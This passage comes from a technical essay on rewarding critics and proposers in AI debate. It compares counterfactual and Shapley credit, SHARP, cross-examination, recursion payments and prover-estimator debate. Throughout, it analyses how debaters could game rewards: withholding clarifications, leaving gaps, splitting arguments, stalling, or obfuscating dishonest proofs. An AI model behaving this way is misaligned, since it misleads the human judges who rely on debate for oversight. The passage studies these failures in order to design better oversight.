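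The same split works for the proof example, with the judge's belief in place of the patient's condition. Start from the actual debate, which ends at 0.9. Keep the objection, but let the proposer act as it would have after silence. It then gives the missing reason with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves the judge at 0.4, so the judge's average belief is

$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.4=0.50.$$

Now remove the objection too, and the average rises to 0.66. The total effect of the objection is therefore

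$$\underbrace{0.90-0.66}_{+0.24}=\underbrace{(0.90-0.50)}_{\text{through the reply: }+0.40}+\underbrace{(0.50-0.66)}_{\text{direct: }-0.16}.$$

The direct effect is negative because the objection is misleading unless someone answers it. The effect through the reply is larger and positive.

How the effect splits between the objection itself and the reply depends on where we start. If we start from silence and add only the reply that the objection would have drawn, the judge goes from 0.66 to 0.9, so the effect through the reply is 0.24. Adding the objection then changes nothing, because the reply has already dealt with it. In the actual debate, the reply both supplies the missing reason and undoes the damage from the objection, but if nobody objected, only the missing reason is needed. This is why Triantafyllou and colleagues don't measure both parts from the same starting point. Measuring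 both from silence here would give 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08 instead of the true total of 0.24.

The critic's reward should be the total effect of the objection. Rewarding only the effect through the reply would encourage more damaging objections, even though that effect is what made this objection useful. If the objection had lowered the judge's belief to 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the same reply had still brought it to 0.9, the effect through the reply would have been 0.56, but the judge would have been no better off. Splitting the total is more useful for finding out why an objection helped.

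One generally can't work out these effects from records of past decisions alone, so Triantafyllou and colleagues need an assumption called noise monotonicity. It roughly means that one can order the possible outcomes so that raising the hidden random factor never lowers the result. Experimenters with access to the debaters can instead construct the mixed case by taking what the proposer writes after silence and placing it after the objection. But the judge would then see a proposer ignoring an objection, which might itself look suspicious.

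### Two critics with the same objection

Suppose there are two critics, and each would raise the point about the factor of 8 regardless of the other. If we remove either critic, the other still objects, the proposer still replies, and the judge still reaches 0.9. So each critic's credit is 0, although together they added 0.24. Shapley attribution avoids this by also counting what each critic adds when the other is absent.

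Li and colleagues regard zero credit for a redundant agent as an advantage of CCPO, because it discourages free-riding. It can also discourage useful objections. Suppose objecting reduces a critic's reward by 0.06, and each of two critics independently objects with probability $q$. An objection adds something only when the other critic is silent, so its expected credit is $0.24(1-q)$. This equals the reduction when $q=0.75$. Both critics then stay silent in one debate out of sixteen, even though one objection would have added 0.24, four times the reduction.

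A similar problem arises when a single critic has several turns. If the critic would raise the same point later, removing its first objection only delays the clarification, so that objection gets little or no credit. Yang and colleagues also found, using Gemma, that a message's value depends on which other messages accompany it. Credit measured by removing one message at a time therefore applies only to the exchange in which it was measured.

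### Withheld clarifications

The credit also depends on how forthcoming the proposer is. If the proposer volunteers the missing reason with probability $v$, the objection is worth

$$0.9-\big(0.9v+0.6(1-v)\big)=0.3(1-v).$$

If the proposer stops volunteering clarifications altogether, the credit rises from 0.24 to 0.30. The judge gains nothing from this, since the debate with the objection still ends at 0.9. The credit rises only because the debate without the objection has become worse.

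A critic acting alone can't exploit this, since it doesn't control the proposer. But if the two debaters share the critic's credit, they gain 0.06 when the proposer waits for an objection. They can also gain by leaving gaps in the opening, because an objection to a complete proof adds nothing. Wolpert and Tumer's guarantee fails here because it requires that the rewarded players can't affect the comparison. Rewarding both debaters for the judge's final belief in the truth, without subtracting anything, would remove the incentive to withhold. However, the critic could then receive 0.9 for doing nothing when the proposer was thorough.

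One remedy is to run the comparison with a saved copy of the proposer from before training. If that copy still volunteers the reason one time in five, withholding it no longer raises the objection's credit. But the comparison goes out of date. If the current proposer learns to explain every step, a wrong objection contributes nothing, but the critic would still receive 0.24 for it.

### When nobody knows the answer

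Experimenters can find out what would have happened without an objection by rerunning the debate with the objection left out. But they can't learn from the rerun whether the claim is true, which they need to know to judge whether the objection improved the outcome.

Suppose a trainer thinks the claim is true with probability $t$, and a move changes the judge's final belief in the claim by $\delta$. The change helps if the claim is true and hurts by the same amount if it is false, so the expected credit is

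$$t\delta-(1-t)\delta=(2t-1)\delta.$$

A trainer who doesn't know whether the claim is true has $t=0.5$ and must give every move zero credit. If the trainer instead sets $t$ to the judge's final belief of 0.9, the useful objection gets 0.19, which looks reasonable. But if the proposer had persuaded the judge of a false claim just as firmly, the objection that led to that belief would have received the same 0.19.

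Chen and colleagues note that a judge's variability adds noise to the reward, which averaging over more reruns can reduce. But more reruns don't help when a judge falls for the same bad argument every time, and C3 will then give precise credit for misleading the judge. Chen and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by using mathematics problems with known answers.

Trainers could compute the credit on questions like these and hope that critics apply what they learn to other questions. They could also train a model to predict which messages will help. Yang and colleagues tried several predictors that need little compute for choosing which proposal to remove. Using reruns and known answers to make the choice raised accuracy by 2.56 percentage points over removing a proposal at random. A language model asked to choose without special training gained 0.04 points, and a predictor trained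 for the purpose did slightly worse than chance on new questions. Yang and colleagues didn't test stronger options such as fine-tuned judges, so better predictors may exist, but nobody has shown that a model can reliably identify useful errors in advance.

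## Sharing credit by the Shapley value

When two critics would make the same objection, removing either one changes nothing. Comparing the debate with and without each critic therefore gives both zero credit, even though their joint gain is 0.24. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, gives each critic half of that gain. Its shares also add up to the total gain, whereas crediting the objection and the reply in full gives out 0.74 in rewards for a gain of 0.3.

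To calculate it, imagine the players joining one at a time. Each receives whatever it adds on joining, and its share is the average over every order in which the players could join. If $v(S)$ is the value that a group $S$ can produce without the others, player $i$'s share among $n$ players is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v\big(B_\pi\cup\{i\}\big)-v(B_\pi)\Big).$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$, and $B_\pi$ is the group of players who join before player $i$ in $\pi$. With two players there are two orders, so each has weight one half.

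Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Nullity: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players work on two tasks, a player's share of the combined value is the sum of its shares in each.

With the proposer's behaviour held fixed, either critic's objection raises the judge's final belief from 0.66 to 0.9, and a second objection adds nothing. Each critic adds 0.24 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so its credit is the average, 0.12. Sharing credit this way removes the temptation to stay silent and hope that the other critic objects. If a critic loses 0.06 by objecting, it still makes a net gain when the other objects too. Both will then object every time, although one objection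 would be enough.

The Shapley value requires a joint value to divide. The calculations below use the change in the judge's belief in the truth, so someone has to know the truth to compute it. They don't use the debaters' total reward because, when the proposer receives $r$ and the critic $1-r$, that total is 1 whatever they say.

### What the reply is worth alone

In the proof example, the objection and the reply are the two players, and value is the change from the judge's 0.6 after the opening. Together they bring the judge to 0.9, a value of 0.3. The objection alone brings the judge to 0.4, a value of −0.2. The debate doesn't show what the reply would be worth alone, because the judge never read it without the objection.

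Suppose the reply would bring the judge to 0.9 unprompted, since it contains the missing reason. Its value alone is then 0.3, and the shares are

$$\phi_{\text{objection}}=\tfrac12(-0.2)+\tfrac12(0.3-0.3)=-0.1,$$

$$\phi_{\text{reply}}=\tfrac12(0.3)+\tfrac12\big(0.3-(-0.2)\big)=0.4.$$

Now suppose the reply is meaningless without the objection, as it would be if the proposer had written only "No, because they are consecutive." Alone, it leaves the judge at 0.6, so its value is 0:

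$$\phi_{\text{objection}}=\tfrac12(-0.2)+\tfrac12(0.3-0)=0.05,$$

$$\phi_{\text{reply}}=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12\big(0.3-(-0.2)\big)=0.25.$$

In general, if the reply alone would bring the judge to $b$, the objection's share is $(0.7-b)/2$, which is positive only when $b$ is below 0.7. A proposer can therefore turn the critic's credit into a penalty by writing a reply that makes sense by itself.

The objection also gets positive credit only if the reply does more than refute it. If the reply only returned the judge to 0.6, the objection would get −0.1 and the reply +0.1.

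Formal argumentation, which studies graphs of arguments that attack and support one another, has a similar measure. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) describes two ways to calculate how much one argument contributes to another's strength, by removing it and by the Shapley value. In these graphs, an argument's final strength depends only on its initial strength and on its attackers and supporters. A supporting reply therefore supports the claim whether or not anyone objected, and in that case the objection gets −0.1. The graph cannot show that the objection caused somebody to write the reply.

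### Allowing only the actual order

Half of the orders in these averages put the reply before the objection, which can't happen in the debate. *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* (Faigle and Kern, 1992) averages only over orders that respect a given precedence. Here the only such order is the objection followed by the reply, so the objection gets 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the reply gets 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Crediting each argument for how far it moves the judge towards the truth gives the same values.

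The constraint usually leaves more than one order. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) gives an example in which player 1 has a left glove, players 2 and 3 each have a right glove, and only a pair is worth anything. Player 1's ordinary share is two thirds. If player 2 may not join first, four orders remain, and player 1's share falls to one half, while players 2 and 3 get one quarter each.

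Symmetry no longer holds under such constraints. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) describes a replacement rule, which divides any value that requires several players in proportion to how often each comes last among them in the allowed orders. In the proof example, the objection alone causes a loss of 0.2, and the objection and reply together produce a further gain of 0.5. The reply always comes last, so it gets the whole 0.5.

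We can also account for the reply's dependence on the objection with the permission value of Gilles, Owen and van den Brink, in which a player contributes nothing until the players it depends on are present. *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* contrasts its own approach with this one. Under the permission value, all orders still count, but a reply that joins first is worth nothing until the objection arrives. This is the second calculation above, which gives the objection +0.05. The critic can therefore receive a small reward or the largest penalty of any version, depending on how we build the dependence into the rule.

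### Treating the debaters as players

Instead of dividing credit between two messages, we can divide it between the two debaters and rerun the debate to see what each does without the other. If the critic is silent, the judge reaches 0.66 on average, a value of 0.06. If the critic objects and the proposer says nothing, the judge ends at 0.4. The shares are

$$\phi_{\text{critic}}=\tfrac12(-0.2)+\tfrac12(0.3-0.06)=0.02,$$

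$$\phi_{\text{proposer}}=\tfrac12(0.06)+\tfrac12\big(0.3-(-0.2)\big)=0.28.$$

| Assumption | Objection or critic | Reply or proposer |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone would bring the judge to 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| The reply is meaningless without the objection | +0.05 | 0.25 |
| Only the actual order counts | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| The debaters are the players, with reruns | +0.02 | 0.28 |

Every row adds up to 0.3. The last row seems the most defensible, because it relies on what the proposer would have written. A silent critic gets 0, so this critic has a reason to object, but a very weak one, because it gains only 0.02 for improving the judge's final belief by 0.24. The gain is small because the other half of the average counts against it the harm the objection would have done if nobody had answered.

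That deduction can outweigh the benefit. If the proposer volunteers the reason with probability $p$, the critic's share is $0.05-0.15p$, which is negative once $p$ exceeds one third. At $p=0.5$, objecting still leaves the judge 0.15 better informed than staying silent would, but the critic's share is $-0.025$. Training would then discourage a useful objection, even though the reward depends on the truth.

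The proposer's share is $0.25+0.15p$, so it earns a larger share by being forthcoming. This avoids one weakness of counterfactual credit, which is that the credit grows when the proposer withholds its clarification. Two debaters who pool their Shapley shares can't gain by withholding it, because the shares always add up to 0.3.

A proposer could still gain by leaving a gap in the opening, unless the opening also earns credit. If only later moves count, a complete opening earns the proposer nothing, while leaving a gap and going through the exchange that follows earns 0.28. If the opening also earns credit for the change in belief it produces, a complete proof earns 0.3 more at the start than one with a gap, so the proposer gains 0.02 overall by writing the complete proof.

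In the debate about the false claim that $p^2-1$ is divisible by 48, the wrong objection earns the critic much more credit because it moves the judge toward the truth even when nobody answers it. The judge's belief in the truth rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after the objection and to 0.9 after the reply. Without the objection, it would have been 0.5 on average. The critic therefore gets $\tfrac12(0.2)+\tfrac12(0.4)=0.3$ and the proposer gets 0.2.

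### Sharing credit over time

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply the Shapley value to the successive actions of a single learner. They take a recorded run, replace some of its actions with ones from a baseline policy, and measure how the reward changes. The learner repeats its other recorded actions as long as the situation matches the recording, and chooses afresh once it differs. The proposer also chose afresh in the rerun above, when its turn came after a silent critic.

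Li and colleagues' method gives the same result when silence is the baseline for both debaters, with 0.02 for the objection and 0.28 for the reply. In training, however, they use the learner's current policy as the baseline. Suppose the critic objects half the time and the proposer always clears up an objection. Replacing the objection with a typical move lowers the judge's final belief by 0.12 on average, whether or not the reply is also replaced. Replacing only the reply leaves the belief unchanged, because the proposer's typical reply is just as good. So the objection gets 0.12 in credit, which equals its advantage, and the reply gets 0.

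Their experiments show the same dependence on the baseline. In a small grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Nearly every step got similar credit when the baseline was random actions, but the steps after the door got almost none when the baseline could already walk towards the goal.

Li and colleagues prove that the policy that maximises the sum of these credits also maximises the original reward. Their result applies to a learner that receives the credit for every step, but a critic receives credit only for its own steps, so a gain of 0.24 can shrink to an incentive of 0.02.

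They also tested the method on simple learning problems. In one with 100 steps, the first action led either to a branch where skill decided the reward or to one where luck did. The method succeeded more often than ten others when rewards were noisy, but several of the others matched or beat it when they weren't. In another problem, the learner had to make a long series of correct choices while ignoring tempting shortcuts. Only this method kept working when the series was 15 steps or longer, but it simulated 16 altered runs for every real one, so it didn't reduce the total amount of simulation.

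### Choosing a line of argument for the credit

So far we have considered how to divide the value of a given debate, but debaters also choose which debate to have. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, ask whether a fair rule can give someone a reason to choose well. In their model, a creator can reach a result by several routes, such as proving a theorem from scratch or building on someone else's lemma. The routes can differ in total value and in who contributes. A rule is incentive compatible if the route that earns the creator the most credit always has the highest total value, provided the creator can contribute something on at least one route.

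They prove that with two or more routes, no incentive-compatible rule can satisfy efficiency, nullity and submodularity together. Submodularity is a weaker form of additivity that requires overlapping contributions to earn no extra credit when counted together. The Shapley value and Faigle and Kern's version of it both satisfy all three conditions.

The first step of the proof shows that efficiency and submodularity make credit depend only on the chosen route. It splits the value into a part available on that route and a part available on the others. The second part is worth nothing on the chosen route, so by efficiency nobody gets credit for it. Submodularity then implies that including it can't raise anyone's share, and since the total stays the same, it can't lower anyone's share either.

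The second step is an example with two routes. On the first, the creator does all the work and the result is worth a tiny amount $\delta$, so the creator gets $\delta$. On the second, someone else has already done all the work and the result is worth 1, but the creator gets 0 by nullity. The rule therefore favours the first route, however small $\delta$ is.

In a debate, the creator could be a critic deciding what to argue after another critic has found a decisive flaw. If it keeps the debate on that flaw, the judge's belief in the truth rises by 0.3, but the other critic gets all the credit. If it diverts the debate to a minor point of its own, the judge's belief rises by only 0.003, but it gets all the credit, so a Shapley reward favours the diversion.

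Doron-Arad and Mossel also show that giving up submodularity solves the problem. One rule that works splits the total equally among everyone who could have contributed on some route. Each player gets a fixed fraction of the total, so each wants it to be as large as possible. In the proof example, a critic with half the total gets 0.15 for objecting and 0.03 for staying silent. This rule encourages the useful objection much more strongly than the Shapley value does, but it gives both debaters the same credit however little one of them helped.

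The theorem assumes that adding a contributor never lowers the value and that credit is never negative. A wrong objection violates the first assumption, because alone it takes the judge from 0.6 to 0.4, and several of the credits calculated above are negative. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the proof example. But Shapley rewards can favour the worse choice there too, since the critic loses 0.025 by making a useful objection. The theorem also doesn't rule out using counterfactuals to define the values that the rule divides, as the reruns do.

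### Own success, team reward and Shapley reward

Equal sharing is essentially a team reward. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of training with team rewards. They trained groups of four copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, to search collections of software documentation for pairs of passages that contradict each other. The researchers had planted 20 contradictions in each collection. A group's score was the F1 of its members' combined list of claims.

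They compared several rewards, including each agent's own score, the group's score, and a reward based on Shapley shares. After 40 training steps, they tested the models in groups of four and eight on 16 new collections. Precision is the percentage of reported contradictions that were correct.

| Reward | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
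| None (untrained) | 33.3 | 10.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Own success | 12.2 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Team reward | 15.3 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 15.9 | 49.7 | 20.1 |

Rewarding agents for their own success made the groups worse, although an agent working alone more than doubled its F1. The explanation lies in when a doubtful claim is worth reporting. If a list has $r$ claims, $h$ of them correct, and there are $t$ contradictions to find, its F1 is $2h/(r+t)$. Adding a claim that is correct with probability $q$ raises the expected score when

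$$\frac{2(h+q)}{r+t+1}>\frac{2h}{r+t},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{h}{r+t}=\frac{F_1}{2}.$$

An agent with a low individual score therefore gains by reporting very doubtful claims, and the group's list fills with errors. A team reward has a different weakness, because every agent gets the same amount no matter who made the errors.

He and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example of three agents, in which each correct finding adds 0.25 to the group's score and each wrong claim subtracts 0.0625. The first agent reports two correct findings, the second repeats one of them and adds a wrong claim, and the third makes three wrong claims. The group scores 0.25, and a team reward gives each agent that score. The Shapley shares are 0.375, 0.0625 and −0.1875, because the first two agents split the credit for the duplicated finding and each agent loses points only for its own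 wrong claims.

The results support Shapley sharing as a way to discourage careless claims. The gain was large for groups of four, but for groups of eight the F1 was only 0.6 points above the untrained model's. The task also suits the rule better than debate does. He and colleagues calculate the shares from the finished claims, without checking whether one agent's mistake led another to a correct finding. An answer key identifies the wrong claims, and a wrong claim always lowers the score, so a wrong objection would count as an error even if it was useful.

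Their reward could change that, because it passes half of each agent's positive share to the agents whose messages that agent cites. The reward used in training also includes some of the team's score. Suppose a reply counts as citing the objection it answers. When the reply alone would bring the judge to 0.9, the objection starts with −0.1 and the reply with 0.4. Passing on half the reply's share gives the objection +0.1 and the reply 0.2. This would reward a critic for drawing a good reply, but it would also reward a baseless objection that a proposer happened to answer well. In a version of the search task where each agent could open only part of the documentation, F1 rose by 3.0 points after 20 steps when credit was passed along citations and by 2.5 when it was not, a difference well within the uncertainty.

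### SHARP

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training a planner, which divides a question into subtasks, and workers, which carry them out with web search and other tools. One model plays all the roles. Each agent's reward combines the accuracy of the final answer, the agent's marginal credit and a small bonus for valid tool use.

SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy) calculates a worker's marginal credit as the accuracy of the actual run minus the accuracy after masking that worker's contribution and keeping the others. The planner gets a multiple of the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. Despite its name, SHARP doesn't average a worker's marginal credit over the orders in which workers could be added, so two workers who find the same fact can both get nothing, a weakness the Shapley value is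 meant to fix. SHARP would also give nothing to a wrong objection that is useful only for the reply it draws, because masking the objection would leave the reply in the transcript.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SHARP averaged 32.56% on four sets of research questions. The best competing method, which gave every agent the same accuracy reward, averaged 30.81%. On the one set related to the training data, SHARP scored 50.76% and the competing method 47.00%. The score was 47.60% when only the planner received marginal credit and 48.00% when only the workers did. This test had 200 questions, so SHARP's 3.76-point lead over the competing method is about eight answers. On another set, SHARP led by only 0.19 points.

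The share of worker calls that lowered accuracy fell from 5.48% with the rival to 4.40%. In one call categorized as "harmful", the worker was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781 and explained that formal parties did not yet exist. When the worker's answer was masked, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican", which scored higher. A worker can therefore lose credit for a correct clarification if the measure being divided is wrong, even if the rule divides it carefully.

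### Splitting one argument into several

Shapley shares depend on how many players there are, so a debater may gain by dividing one argument into several. In the earlier case where the reply is meaningless without the objection, the objection alone causes a loss of 0.2, and adding the reply produces a gain of 0.5, which the two split equally. The proposer could instead reply in two messages, arguing in the first that the factors are consecutive even numbers and in the second that one of them is therefore a multiple of 4. If the judge needs both, the three messages split the 0.5 equally. The proposer's total rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and the objection's share falls from 0.05 to −0.03.

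If the proposer splits its reply into $k$ necessary parts, it gets $k/(k+1)$ of the joint gain. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same formula for people who supply data under several names, and proves that no rule that follows the Shapley value exactly can prevent them from gaining credit this way. The critic can also gain by splitting. If it splits its objection into two necessary parts and the proposer keeps its reply whole, the critic's total rises from 0.05 to 0.13.

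Splitting doesn't always increase a player's share. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) gives an example in which a player raises its share from one half to two thirds by splitting into two voters, but cuts it to one sixth by splitting into five.

Repeating an argument is different from dividing it. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying a contribution under a second name never lowers a player's total Shapley payment when contributions are worth less the more others have already joined. A wrong objection is worth more when the proposer is there to answer it, so this result doesn't apply. Suppose two critics make the same objection and the proposer is the third player. Each critic adds −0.2 if it joins first, 0.24 if it joins right after the proposer and before the other critic, and 0 otherwise. Its share is

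$$\tfrac13(-0.2)+\tfrac16(0.24)\approx-0.03.$$

A single critic would have received +0.02. The equal split of 0.12 each, which first made the Shapley value attractive, therefore depends on leaving the proposer out of the division.

Counting each debater as one player, however many messages it writes, means that it can't gain credit by splitting an argument across several messages. This rule doesn't help if one developer can enter several copies of a model as separate critics.

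### The cost of calculating shares

Calculating the Shapley value exactly for $n$ players requires the value of all $2^n$ groups, which is four groups for two debaters and 1,024 for ten separate messages. *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* proves that every exact algorithm for the general problem takes an exponential number of operations. One can instead estimate the Shapley value by sampling random orders of the players and averaging what each player adds.

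Even two debaters can require many reruns when judges are noisy. If each rerun again ends in a single yes-or-no vote, estimating the critic's share of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 2,000 votes for each of the four groups. SHARP needs only one comparison per worker, but calculating its marginal credits still raised the time for each training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained model then used about 8,300 tokens to answer each question, down from 9,100.

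Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward &amp; Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a method that uses sampled orders to give each agent a Shapley share, then divides the share among that agent's messages. The share can be negative. A judge labels each message $s=+1$ if it pushes in the direction of the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it pushes the other way, and 0 if it does neither. If the agent's share is $\phi$ and it wrote $k$ messages with an average label of $\bar s$, a message gets

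$$\phi\left(\frac1k+\lambda(s-\bar s)\right),$$

where $\lambda$, at most one half, controls how much the labels matter. An agent's messages always add up to its share.

Suppose a critic with a share of −0.1 makes the wrong objection and later admits the mistake. If the labels are +1 and −1 and $\lambda$ is one quarter, the objection gets −0.075 and the admission −0.025, so the critic loses less for the message that corrects its error. But if reruns give the critic a positive share of 0.02, the judge again faces the hard question of whether the objection helped because of what it said or because of the reply it drew, even though the labels are supposed to make judging easier.

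When the whole exchange fails, there is no positive value to divide. Yang and colleagues then look for the first message that made it go wrong and train the model to prefer a better alternative. Later messages can still earn credit for trying to fix the problem. If the proposer in the proof example failed to answer and the judge rejected the true claim, the objection would probably count as the first error and be penalized, even though the same words would have earned a Shapley share after a good reply.

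Yang and colleagues suggest finding the error by binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the transcript that could contain it. This works reliably only if an exchange never recovers once it has gone wrong. In a long debate, a reply may correct one error before another makes the answer wrong, and the search may then find the later one. They present the proposal as theory and leave experiments for later work.

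## Changing the rules of debate so that wrong objections are not needed

All these credit rules try to assign the right credit to a false statement after the critic has made it. The objection about the factor of 8 was useful only because it drew out a missing reason, and the critic could have asked for that reason instead. Some researchers have therefore worked on changing the rules of debate. They want a critic to be able to get an explanation without saying anything false, and a debater who pursues a hopeless point to be penalized.

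Rules that let the critic ask for an explanation also have to give someone a reason to want it. Under a verdict reward, the critic gets 0.34 for staying silent but only 0.1 for a question that draws the same clarification as the wrong objection, which is the same reward it gets for the objection itself.

### Questioning a saved copy

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions before judges who didn't know the physics. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often dodge a question, pretend not to understand it or steer the debate elsewhere.

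The team therefore introduced a stricter format. In each round, both debaters support their positions with a few short claims and may object to the other's claims. A debater can challenge an objection or concede it, in which case it becomes part of the debater's own argument. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the last round decides the whole debate, as in the rule that Christiano described to Demski. But the format still encourages some weak objections. Barnes and colleagues point out that a debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to make any objection that has more than a 10% chance of succeeding.

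Vague wording remained a problem. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four, by counting three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, only 7 lies between 5 and 10. As long as the word stays vague, the debater can switch to whichever meaning the opponent isn't attacking.

Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The opponent may question a copy of the debater as it was when it made an earlier statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adapt its answer to the opponent's line of attack. This happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the answers all give the statement the same meaning, the opponent can tell which step to attack. If they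 disagree, it can show the judge the contradiction.

In the proof that $p^2-1$ is divisible by 48, cross-examination makes the wrong objection unnecessary. The critic asks a copy of the proposer why the product is divisible by 16, and the copy answers that both factors are even and one is a multiple of 4. The critic shows this answer to the judge and earns 0.9, the same as for its mistaken objection, without saying anything false.

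In the true proof about 24, the copy supplies the missing reason. Showing that reason to the judge would leave the critic with 0.1, so the critic keeps it private and the judge stays at 0.66 on average. The critic no longer makes a false objection, but the judge doesn't get the clarification. Barnes and colleagues told judges to treat a lack of further objections as a sign that the remaining claims would hold up, which might recover part of the loss, but they doubted that this was the right way to update.

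Suppose instead that the judge sees every answer. A critic who knows that the claim is true will then not ask. But a critic who can't tell whether it faces the true proof or the false one may still ask. If it thinks the claim is true with probability $t$, it expects $0.1t+0.9(1-t)$ from asking and $0.34t+0.5(1-t)$ from silence, so it does better by asking whenever $t$ is below 0.625. An uncertain critic may therefore get the judge more information than one who knows whether the claim is true.

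Cross-examination may also be hard to train. A debater has an incentive to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model, but also to give the same answers as its own saved copies. Barnes and colleagues suspected that a game with these incentives has no equilibrium.

### Paying to continue

A dishonest debater can also stall. If the debater who chooses the next topic is picked at random each time, one of them can keep returning to the same question, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can check. The OpenAI team addressed this with the recursion payment. At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. The debate ends if neither will, and if both will, one of them is picked at random to choose.

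Barnes defended this idea in a discussion with Rohin Shah about circular arguments like the one Shah had raised against market making. Shah thought debate could handle short circular arguments, because the judge sees the whole line of argument and the opponent can point out the repetition. Barnes suggested recursion payments as a more general fix, since a debater who keeps paying to pursue claims that never resolve will lose. Shah asked whether the fee would instead fall on the honest debater, who seemed to need to follow the circle to expose it, paying at each step.

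Barnes replied that the honest debater doesn't need to follow the circular argument. By default, the judge trusts a claim only if both debaters accept it, so the honest debater can give a different answer and decline to pay to continue. If the dishonest debater also declines, the judge trusts neither answer. If the dishonest debater pays, it keeps arguing in a circle until the debate ends, and then loses. When the dishonest debater disputes a sound claim, the honest one pays to continue and reaches something the judge can verify. Shah asked whether it was a stalemate if nobody paid, and how the judge should then decide. Barnes said that the judge ignores claims with only circular support, while the honest debater pays to establish the claims it needs.

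This answers Shah for circular arguments, but an honest debater still has to pay whenever someone disputes a sound claim. Suppose the proposer pays a fee $f$ to answer the objection about the factor of 8, and the critic collects the fee so that the rewards still add up to one. Answering raises the judge's belief from 0.4 to 0.9, so the proposer will pay any fee below 0.5. The critic then gets $0.1+f$, which is more than the 0.34 it would get by staying silent if $f$ exceeds 0.24.

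A fee of 0.3 would therefore make the useful objection worthwhile, but it would also encourage useless ones. For example, a baseless objection might lower the judge's belief to 0.4, and refuting it might only bring the belief back to 0.6. The proposer would gain 0.2 by replying, which is less than the 0.3 fee, so the proposer leaves the objection unanswered and the critic gets 0.6 for it.

Penalizing the critic for a failed objection has the opposite effect. The wrong objection to the true claim, which already scored less than silence, now scores even less. The wrong objection to the claim about 48 is still worth making as long as the penalty is below 0.4. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* uses a large penalty, 2 points. Such penalties can discourage frivolous objections, but they apply to every failed objection, whatever its failure reveals.

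### Flaws that nobody can find

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes described debate as one debater having a tree of claims in its head while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. Cross-examination and recursion payments help only if the second debater can tell which branch to follow, and it can't when the argument is obfuscated.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest proposer says that it is prime, splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that the argument is wrong somewhere, but neither can find where.

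The problem also arose in a physics debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. Barnes and colleagues report that Barnes, playing both sides, could argue from the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that water would squirt farther from one pipe. Without friction, such a difference would have made a perpetual motion machine possible, so the argument had to be wrong, but Barnes couldn't find the flaw.

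If a critic can tell that an argument fails but not which step is wrong, and the rules require it to name the faulty step, it will usually name a sound one. With ten steps and one error, a random guess is wrong nine times out of ten. Some wrong objections therefore arise because the rules require more precision than the critic has.

### Probabilities instead of objections

Prover-estimator debate gives the critic a different job. Instead of objecting, it becomes an estimator and assigns each of the proposer's sub-claims a probability. (The "prover" is the proposer.) A debate goes as follows:

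1. The proposer answers the question and breaks its argument into sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. The proposer picks the sub-claim where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down further.
4. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

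The rounds count down to zero. In round $k$, the proposer receives

$$r_k=c^k\,a_k\,(m_k-p_k)$$

and the estimator receives $-r_k$. Here $p_k$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim now under discussion. The proposer sets $a_k$ to 1 if it says that $p_k$ is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, $m_0$ is the human's judgement, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, a program draws truth values for the new sub-claims from the estimator's own probabilities, and $m_k$ is the conclusion they imply. An estimator whose new probabilities contradict its old ones will therefore tend to lose.

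The factor $c$ is at most one quarter, so the stakes grow at least fourfold each round and are highest when the human decides. This lets an honest proposer recover from earlier losses when it catches the estimator in an error. At the start, the proposer also receives a small reward if its answer matches one drawn at random according to the estimator's opening probability. This reward is $c^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of the first round.

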